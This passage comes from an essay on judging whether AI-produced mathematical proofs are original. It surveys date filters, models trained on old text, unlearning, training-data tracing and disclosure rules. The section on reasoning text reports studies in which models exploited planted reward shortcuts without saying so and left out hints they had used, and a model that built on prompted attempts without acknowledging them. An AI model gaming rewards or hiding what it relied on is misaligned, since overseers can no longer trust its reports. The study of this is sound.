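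A less drastic option is to filter pages by date. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that blocks pages published after a chosen date, along with pages whose date it can't determine. This stops a model from reading a later solution but not from finding a forgotten earlier one, because a 1981 paper would pass any date filter that a test would plausibly use.

Researchers can also check afterwards whether retrieved pages contained the answer. *Agent2World* (2025) looked for any run of ten consecutive words or symbols shared between the reference solution and everything the agent had retrieved, and found none in 50 tasks from two benchmarks. Unlike most of the methods above, this works for a single theorem if you already have the earlier proof. But a proof in different notation may not share ten symbols in a row with the original, and this check would probably have missed the subharmonic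 paper that settles problem 515.

### Models trained only on old text

A more ambitious approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, then ask it for something that people discovered later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training on text up to 1911 and asking for general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the rediscovery of known breakthroughs to test whether AI can produce transformative science.

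Early attempts have mostly failed. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. More often, it just imitated the phrasing of old texts. Hla also gave it Einstein's lift thought experiment, so a correct answer about gravity would have started from one of Einstein's own ideas.

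Keeping later knowledge out of a model is surprisingly hard. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, yet the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through books catalogued with the wrong date, modern introductions to old books, or modern transcription software that inserts them into scanned text. After the main training, Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge brings in modern influence.

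Hla had a similar problem. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of its base model includes some data from after 1900. Leakage can even begin before training, in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built from modern text may give a compact encoding to a term that became common only later.

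*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak. Another test is whether the model gets worse at predicting descriptions of events after its cutoff, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows that this is harder to interpret. Its model of classical Chinese has a nominal cutoff of 1840, but its predictions start to get worse for earlier events, because the court chronicles in its training data stop in 1820. Predictions also get worse for comparison models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contains the test text.

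These models are also much weaker than current ones. Levine and colleagues built a version of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained on modern web text. The modern version did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. Poor transcription is probably one cause. In a controlled comparison, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

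Models trained on pre-1931 text can write some one-line Python programs when shown examples. One of these models, talkie, was given a function that shifts letters forward by five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. This shows some generalisation, but the task is much easier than research mathematics, so we would learn little about GPT-6 Astra if such a model failed to rediscover a theorem.

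The training cutoff also has to precede the prior result, which may be much older than the problem. A model for testing problem 1089 could train only on material from before 1981. If it still found the answer, that would show that the earlier literature was enough to solve the problem, but not how Aletheia solved it.

### Removing a result and asking for it again

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes taking an existing model and removing one result from it. Machine unlearning, which changes a model's parameters to make it forget something, was originally a response to concerns about privacy, copyright and dangerous information. Yang's version has four steps:

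1. **List what to remove.** Choose a result $T$ and identify its "forget-closure", which contains every statement and proof of $T$, along with the lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it.
2. **Remove it.** Apply unlearning to the whole closure.
3. **Check for leftovers.** Ask about $T$ indirectly, look for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and see whether a little extra training brings it back.
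4. **Ask for it again.** Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and check its derivation with a proof assistant or a hidden set of tests.

Yang did not run the experiment, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, with 20 well-known algorithms and three small models. For each algorithm, they trained the model to give readable answers to questions about it without revealing how it worked. They then gave the model a Python interpreter and a programming task that called for the algorithm, with feedback on failed attempts. They allowed 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels.

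| Model after unlearning | Success rate, no hint | Success rate, general hint | Success rate, step-by-step hint | Algorithms recovered without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

Before unlearning, the first and third models could solve almost all the tasks. Afterward, there were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint. These include Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, but also the Moore voting algorithm, which finds a majority item in a list using just one stored candidate and a counter.

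Successes are hard to interpret because the removal was incomplete. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed something about it in 28% of test questions. Zhao and colleagues also removed one algorithm at a time, so close relatives stayed in the model. Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the unvisited point $v$ with the smallest value $d(v)$. After visiting a point $u$, it updates each neighbour by

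$$d(v) \leftarrow \min\big(d(v),\; d(u)+w(u,v)\big),$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the length of the link. Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest network joining all the points, is the same except that it leaves out $d(u)$. A model that remembers Prim's algorithm can therefore reach Dijkstra's by a small adaptation. Yang's forget-closure is meant to exclude this kind of shortcut. (Remembering Dijkstra's algorithm apparently didn't help much in the other direction, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered Prim's without a hint.)

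Failures are also ambiguous, because unlearning damaged other abilities. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68%. When the target was the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which reverses a step used in data compression, the score fell to 46%. Gemma then failed to recover that algorithm, but it might have failed at any task that hard. The success rates with detailed hints show that the models could still write programs, though following instructions takes less ability than inventing a method.

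Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent these algorithms, because leftover knowledge can only raise the rates. But the damage from removing the knowledge lowers them, so I wouldn't rely on the bound.

 The models were also far smaller than the ones now solving research problems.

A less invasive alternative is to leave the model's knowledge in place and hide the cues that might trigger recall. Zhao and colleagues blocked four models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing their parameters. The models' average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, but they could still solve most tasks at least once. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly turns known discoveries into puzzles that omit the field's usual terminology.

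This approach can work for a single theorem, since anyone can reword a problem and try again. But rewording can remove useful information as well as cues. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to identify which of two proposals reinterpreted an existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the proposals used real names and 48% when the researchers had renamed everything, which they take as a sign of recall. But accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two control examples the researchers had invented, where the model presumably had no historical episode to remember.

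Removal is the only one of these designs that targets a particular result, but someone has to decide how much to remove. For problem 1089, removing both the 1981 remark and the 1983 theorem that Aletheia cited would leave the model with a hard bound to prove from scratch. If only the remark were removed, the model would need just one short construction to reach the answer. Removing only the remark is the better test of the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues suspect, because Aletheia cited the 1983 theorem openly. Google DeepMind could run this test, but outsiders can't because they don't have the model's parameters. If the model still found the answer, that would show it can do so without the remark, but not that it did so in December 2025.

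## Tracing an answer to training data

Google DeepMind could check whether the 1981 remark is in Gemini's training data, which would be a simpler test than removing the remark from Gemini. Data tracing links a model's output to the training documents that contain it or contributed to it. One family of methods searches the training text for wording that also appears in the output, and the other estimates which documents changed the model's behaviour.

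### Searching for shared wording

Training sets run to trillions of tokens, far too many to scan from start to finish for every query. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, get around this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the entire training set is one invented sentence from a proof, "every vertex of S has a neighbour outside S". Counting each word as a token, it has nine suffixes:

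1. a neighbour outside S
2. every vertex of S has a neighbour outside S
3. has a neighbour outside S
4. neighbour outside S
5. of S has a neighbour outside S
6. outside S
7. S
8. S has a neighbour outside S
9. vertex of S has a neighbour outside S

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, as entries 7 and 8 are for "S". A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The infini-gram index takes 7 bytes per token. One machine built it for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

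Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use this index to trace answers from OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training material. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. This takes one lookup. The software looks up the whole rest of the answer, and if that isn't in the list, one of the two entries beside the place where it would go shares the most opening words with it. The software then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.
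2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer, and shows them to the user.

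The first three steps, which do most of the work, take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

Suppose a model writes "every vertex of S has a neighbour outside S", and all nine words match a passage in the training text. If "vertex", "neighbour" and "S" each make up 0.001% of that text and the other words 1% each, the product of the nine frequencies is $(10^{-2})^5 \times (10^{-5})^4 = 10^{-30}$. OLMoTrace would almost certainly keep a match that rare.

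If the model calls the set T instead, the argument is the same but the match breaks into two short fragments. "Every vertex of T…" would go just after entry 2, which shares only the words "every vertex of". "Has a neighbour outside T" would go just after entry 3, which shares only "has a neighbour outside". The products for these fragments are $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-11}$. Even if the words came in random order, you would expect the second fragment about 46 times in 4.6 trillion tokens, and it will be much more common in real mathematical writing. OLMoTrace would probably drop both fragments. If it kept them, the ten documents it fetched for each could easily miss the source.

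A real collection could also contain another paper that uses T, since mathematicians often reuse stock sentences. OLMoTrace would then show an exact match with a document that had nothing to do with the proof.

### When the wording changes

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how renaming affects tools that trace computer code to its source. They took fragments from 100,000 programs and gave each frequently used name a 20% chance of becoming a random string. They scored each tool by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the true source, so a tool that always ranks the source first scores 100%.

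| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

HybridSourceTracker is their own system. It picks 100 candidates by comparing vectors, then compares "fingerprints", which are codes computed from short overlapping strings of characters. Changing a name destroys only the fingerprints that touch it, while OLMoTrace loses the whole run. (The gap may be slightly exaggerated, because HybridSourceTracker's scores appear to come from a mix of renamed and unchanged fragments.)

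Gurioli and colleagues leave out code that does the same job in a different way, because it could be a transformation of one source or a generalisation of many. Similarly, a copy of a proof with its symbols renamed has a definite source, but a proof that expresses a familiar idea in new words may not.

Searching by meaning helps find sources that a model has paraphrased. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2025), Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues turned the complete pretraining data of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, into vectors and looked for the passages closest to each output. They divided each output's similarity to those passages by the typical similarity for new human writing of the same kind. For example, if a model's text scores 0.72 and human text scores 0.60, the calibrated score is 1.2, which means the model's text is closer to the training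 data than the human text is.

This calibration is sensible because human mathematicians also repeat each other. The models reused training data over much longer passages than earlier word-matching studies had reported. But the method describes a model's outputs as a group, so a score of 1.2 for a single proof wouldn't show whether that proof had a source.

Searching only part of the training data can reveal widespread duplication, but it is much less useful in a dispute about one theorem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for reworded copies of benchmark questions in all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% random sample of its pretraining data. The search found many exact copies of logic puzzles from one benchmark. But if a proof occurs in a single pretraining document, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

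Exact wording isn't conclusive either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) challenges the usual inference that if a model completes a text word for word, its training set contained a copy. The paper counts a text as part of the training set if the two share even one run of $n$ tokens, so the classification depends on the choice of $n$.

### Estimating influence

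To show that a document contributed to an answer, you would ideally train the model again without that document and see what changed. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document $z$ on a quantity $f$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^\star).$$

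- $\theta^\star$ is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- $f$ is what you want to explain, such as the log-probability the model gives to a particular proof. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises $f$ fastest.
- $L(z,\theta^\star)$ is the model's loss on the document, meaning how badly it predicts the text. Training on $z$ pushes the parameters against the gradient of this loss.
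- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. It measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in each direction, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts a push into a movement.

Deleting $z$ from a set of $N$ documents should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its training "documents" are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss $(\theta-x)^2/2$ on the number $x$. Training sets $\theta$ to the average, 3, and $H$ is 1. If $f$ is $\theta$, the influence of the number 6 is $-(3-6) = 3$. Deleting it should lower $\theta$ by $3/4$, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

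For a language model, the difficulty is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Their approximation, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the result in each direction and adds a small constant to keep the matrix invertible.

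The formula also assumes that training found the single best set of parameters, which it doesn't for large networks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of real retraining. They interpret the estimates more narrowly, as predictions of how the finished model would shift if you adjusted it slightly while holding it near its current state. The estimates could therefore understate the influence of a document that helped the model develop a new way of reasoning early in training.

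Word order also affects measured influence. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had almost no measured influence if phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt. A paper that states a bound before the problem might therefore score near zero.

Researchers check these estimates by deleting the top-ranked documents, retraining, and comparing the result with the effect of deleting other documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, was 22.15 after they removed 300 random passages, 22.45 after they removed the 300 that a simpler gradient method ranked highest, and 23.05 after they removed the 300 that influence functions ranked highest. The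 influence rankings were clearly better than chance, but the test covered only fine-tuning data. Retraining a frontier model from scratch to check its pretraining data would take vastly more compute.

### Facts, procedures and diluted evidence

Ruis and colleagues investigated where two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, got their answers. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Typical examples are "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" for the factual questions and "(7 − 4) × 7" for the reasoning ones.

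For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning tended to demonstrate a method. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and textbook passages that compute $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$ for other points. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others too.

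Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply learned procedures instead of retrieving answers. If the same were true of research mathematics, a proof could depend on hundreds of papers that use a technique without copying any of them. But the study tested school arithmetic, and its findings may not extend to problems as hard as Erdős's. It also searched only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which may have missed rare documents that had more influence. For the larger model, influence was somewhat more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for reasoning than for facts, which counts against the idea that reasoning draws on a broad base of documents.

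Later work gives the finding some support. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult mathematics examples improved coding and easy coding examples improved mathematics, which fits with learning general procedures. On the sampling problem, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) showed that gradient-based tracing can cover the entire 160-billion-token pretraining set of a model with 8 billion parameters, although it traced facts rather than reasoning.

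The most important challenge comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents taught each fact. When each fact came from a single document, EK-FAC ranked that document first about 70% of the time. When each fact came from 50 documents, EK-FAC's top 50 included only about 45% of them. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the question made both methods worse, while ordinary keyword search did well in all of these tests.

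They traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative based on the odds $p/(1-p)$ satisfy

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that the model has learned best thus contribute almost nothing to the score, and averaging over a whole document dilutes their contribution further. Using the odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the simplest method's result from 1% to 100% in one test. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. With EK-FAC, accuracy dropped by 46% when they used both changes, compared with 30% without them, so the corrected ranking placed more of the documents that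 mattered at the top.

This weakness could explain part of what Ruis and colleagues saw. A model is nearly certain that "3 × 7 =" continues with "21", so a training document containing that line would get little weight whether or not the model had relied on it. The weakness can't explain everything, because the method did find documents stating the factual answers. Repeating the experiment with the corrected loss would help, but Yu and colleagues tested only single-token answers and leave multi-step reasoning to future work.

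### Successors to influence functions

The most accurate new methods follow the training process itself. Give every training document a weight of 1 and treat the final model's output $f$ as a function of those weights. The derivative of $f$ with respect to the weights, taken through the entire training run, is called a metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains how *MAGIC* (2025) uses it. Deleting a set of documents $S$ means changing their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in $f$ is

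$$-\sum_{i\in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

One metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible deletion of training data. For deletions of 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of nearly 1 with the results of retraining, while older methods often scored below 0.4. MAGIC was less accurate for larger deletions. Computing a metagradient requires the training data and the whole training procedure, so only the developer of a closed model could do it.

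To trace a model's output to its training data, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model slightly towards one of its own outputs, and slightly away from it, and see which training documents become easier or harder for it to predict. They still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

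Frontier models are trained in several stages, which makes tracing harder. According to *DebugLM* (2026), attribution becomes unstable when the data and objectives change between stages. *DebugLM* proposes attaching source tags to the data during training so that the model learns where its material came from. Tags could help with future models, but it is too late to add them to the training runs behind the results of 2025 and 2026.

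### What a trace could settle

Nobody appears to have published a trace of an announced AI discovery to the training documents behind it. In its mathematical example, a competition problem, OLMoTrace found the line $\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!(10-4)!} = 210$ word for word in OLMo's post-training data. Many textbooks contain that calculation, so the match is weak evidence of how the model solved the problem. Liu and colleagues, who developed OLMoTrace, warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

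*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of discovery, and it looks at how often models succeed. It builds on an old statistical estimate that if 30% of the examples in a sample occur only once, the next example has about a 30% chance of being new. The team fine-tuned models on chemical formulas, varying the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models then had to propose materials that were added to a database after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

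The models found more of these materials as the share of one-off examples grew, even when the number of different combinations stayed the same. They also gave more wrong answers on unseen materials from the same database as the training data. This suggests what sort of training set encourages discoveries, but it can't show which papers contributed to any particular discovery.

In most disputes over novelty, someone has already found the earlier paper. The developer can then search its training data for the paper's title or a distinctive passage, which works even if the model's proof uses different wording or variable names. OpenAI could run this search to test Miller's belief that the company trained its models on his 2016 paper with Cohn.

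A match in the training data would show that a model had access to an argument during training, but not that it drew on it for its answer. A match therefore wouldn't settle whether the First Proof systems had recalled Schwartz's paper or downloaded it. Finding no match would be evidence against recall, but the argument might still be in the data as a paraphrase, a translation or a summary in a survey. A model trained on another model's answers could also learn an argument whose original source isn't in its own data.

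Influence estimates could in principle show whether a model used a particular document, and they can sometimes link a question to documents in another language. Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents for English questions often stated the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. For problem 1089, though, deleting either the 1981 remark or the 1983 theorem might change little because the other would remain. Each could therefore have a low score even if the model depended on the pair.

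Tracing an answer to training data requires access to that data, and influence methods also require the model's parameters. The leading laboratories publish neither for their best models, so outsiders can test these methods only on open models, which didn't produce the disputed results. A laboratory could search its training data for a specific paper without releasing the rest, but outsiders would have to trust its report.

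## Search logs, reasoning text and disclosure

Whoever runs an AI system can also record the run. A search log lists the queries the system sent, the results that came back and the pages it opened. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text the model generates while working towards an answer. Either record can show where an idea came from when the finished proof doesn't, but outsiders seldom see these records.

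A search log showing that a model opened the decisive paper is strong evidence that the model used it. Even if the log doesn't list the paper, the model may have recalled the key step from training or read it in a search preview, a survey or a forum comment.

Such a log is more useful when other evidence already shows that the model drew on a particular paper. ProofCouncil's proof about the Möbius band reuses Schwartz's arbitrary labels, so it almost certainly comes from his paper. If the log of that run shows no download of the paper, or of anything that quotes it, the model probably recalled it from training.

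### The scan of Aletheia's reasoning

When people found that the result of a correct Aletheia proof was already in print, Feng and colleagues scanned the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had taken the solution directly from the earlier source. If they found none, they called the proof an independent rediscovery.

The label therefore covers every case in which the scan didn't detect the model using the source. Feng and colleagues note that Aletheia could still have depended on an earlier solution, either by finding it in an intermediate source, such as a later paper that repeats the argument, or by learning it during pretraining. A closer reading of the logs might reveal an intermediate source, but it can't rule out pretraining, because a remembered argument can look the same as a new one.

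A scan like this also requires knowing which source to look for. The team could not check whether Aletheia had opened the 1981 paper on problem 1089 until people had found the remark in it. For the proofs that still seem new, the team has no such paper to look for. The logs could list a page that contains the answer in a form nobody has recognised.

Logs can also help settle who found a result first. Feng and colleagues say that internal logs can verify the date of Aletheia's counterexample for problem 397, which it found before GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle did, but they chose to cede priority. Outsiders would have to trust Google DeepMind about the date.

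The team's paper presents solutions that people rewrote, so the team promised to upload Aletheia's unedited outputs. Readers could use those outputs to check the rewriting, but they would need the reasoning logs to repeat the scan.

### Does reasoning text reveal what a model used?

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model picks B without the hint, but picks C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C, the hint presumably changed the answer, and an honest account of the model's reasoning should mention it. The researchers used six kinds of hint and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

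When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models mentioned it less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed derivation isn't good evidence that a model worked without help.

Training Claude to get correct answers on difficult tasks raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

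The formula for a failed literature search shows how little silence tells us. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model relied on some source, and that it mentions a source it has used 25% of the time. If its reasoning doesn't mention the source, the chance that it relied on it becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5}\approx 0.43.$$

With R1's rate of 39%, the result is about 0.38.

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question like those in these tests without writing anything down, but it would struggle to find a long proof that way, so its reasoning text for a research proof should contain more of the argument. However, the model can write out all the steps without noting where it learned them. It may also be unable to identify the source of something it learned in training, whereas the hints in these tests were in the prompt, where it could have quoted them.

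The models in the study are now old, but GPT-6 Astra Pro, a much newer model, also built on earlier attempts in its prompt without acknowledging them. It did this in all seven of the OpenConjecture proofs that used those attempts.

Reasoning text is much more informative when it names a source. If a model names a real theorem and its author before starting the argument, that is good evidence that it recalled the result or looked it up.

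### What announcers are asked to disclose

In June 2026 a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), with recommendations for mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies. The group asks authors to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used, and to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. If authors can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

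That last request suits AI proofs well, because sometimes nobody will know where the model got an idea. The Leiden Declaration also makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations, whatever tool they used. It asks companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet at least the same standards. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, which has more than 4,400 signatories.

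The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has produced more detailed guidance for AI companies. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group instead, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

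AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asks a company to search the literature for ideas related to those in each proof, and to cite whoever introduced them "even if the AI lab's model discovered those ideas independently". This is a sensible rule for credit because nobody has to determine whether the model used the earlier paper, but it doesn't show how much the model worked out by itself.

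For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time taken and the estimated cost. When it releases many results together, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve.

First Proof can go further because it runs the systems itself, and it publishes logs and code.

| | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI | First Proof |
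|---|---|---|---|
| Prior literature | Find the sources behind the result | Search for related ideas before release | Organisers screen problems for known answers |
| Attribution | Credit sources, or say why you can't | Cite the first source, even for an independent rediscovery | Referees grade it separately (October 2026) |
| Failed attempts | No request | Report them when releasing many results | Organisers report scores across the whole batch |
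| Human help | Disclose the use of tools | Publish prompts and explain how AI came to be used | None allowed (June 2026) |

AGMAI requests records only for results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks for a preprint, peer review and talks, as for any other paper. Those norms don't require disclosure of prompts or the number of failures, so a company whose staff understand an AI proof could publish it without disclosing either.

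Neither document specifically asks for search logs, though AGMAI encourages companies to release extra material about how they obtained a result. The omission is surprising because a log is the most direct way to show that a system opened an earlier solution.

### Three OpenAI announcements

OpenAI was most open about human help in February 2026, before either document existed. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model that was still in training on the first batch of First Proof problems. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

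The company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". It published all ten attempts, including one for problem 2 that it first thought was probably correct and later judged incorrect. But the appendix gives patterns and example prompts meant to simulate what staff had done, rather than a transcript, so a reader can't work out from them how much a particular suggestion contributed to a proof.

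OpenAI announced ten results in August, after the Leiden Declaration, and expressed respect for the declaration's signatories. It disclosed that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and it released the model's narration of how it had reached each solution. It didn't say how many problems the model had tried or describe a literature search. The roughly $2,000 it cites is the cost of finding these ten solutions and excludes spending on problems the model couldn't solve.

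OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. The declaration asks for the same responsibility for citations, the subject of the sphere packing dispute. On authorship, the declaration says credit should go to people and never to automated systems, while OpenAI thinks that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. Both positions allow citing the people whose ideas the proof uses.

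By October, OpenAI was consulting AGMAI. A week after the guidance came out, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results. The company disclosed how many problems the model had attempted and estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of attempted problems at about 4,000. The release claims results on 372 of them (9%) and full solutions for 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Readers can now see that most attempts failed, which is a big improvement on August. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Outsiders would need both lists of problems to know how much of the difference comes from the choice of problems.

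Only ten of the 372 results come with prompts and reasoning summaries. The other 97% have neither, whereas AGMAI asks for both with every result. Leech and colleagues also object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary can omit a source that appears in the full reasoning, so it is even weaker evidence than the reasoning that Anthropic studied.

AGMAI wants companies to deposit results in repositories that no AI company controls and that record later changes. This would help in disputes over credit, because anyone could see whether a citation was there from the start or was added after a complaint. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revising papers and citations, and says it is looking into community-hosted alternatives.

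### Why laboratories withhold records

OpenAI explained in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hides its models' raw reasoning from users. It wants to be able to monitor that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which works best if it hasn't trained the model to make the text presentable, and it doesn't want to show users unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

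Jim Portegies, who convened the group behind the Leiden Declaration, emphasizes competition more. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, he says that commercial interest makes mathematicians working on AI proofs "retreat behind closed doors." Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but it didn't publish the system's methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

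These reasons are much stronger for raw reasoning than for search logs. A competitor would learn little about how to train a similar model from a list of the papers a model opened, and the list contains no unpolished reasoning. A count of failed attempts is even less sensitive, though it may be embarrassing.

Laboratories also have reasons to delay publishing the results themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that staff were discussing how to tell mathematicians in a way that would help the field prepare. Delay can be useful if the laboratory spends the time searching the literature, as Feng and colleagues did while holding back individual results. When people on social media credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, the team could quickly correct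 them because Aletheia had already found the published solution.

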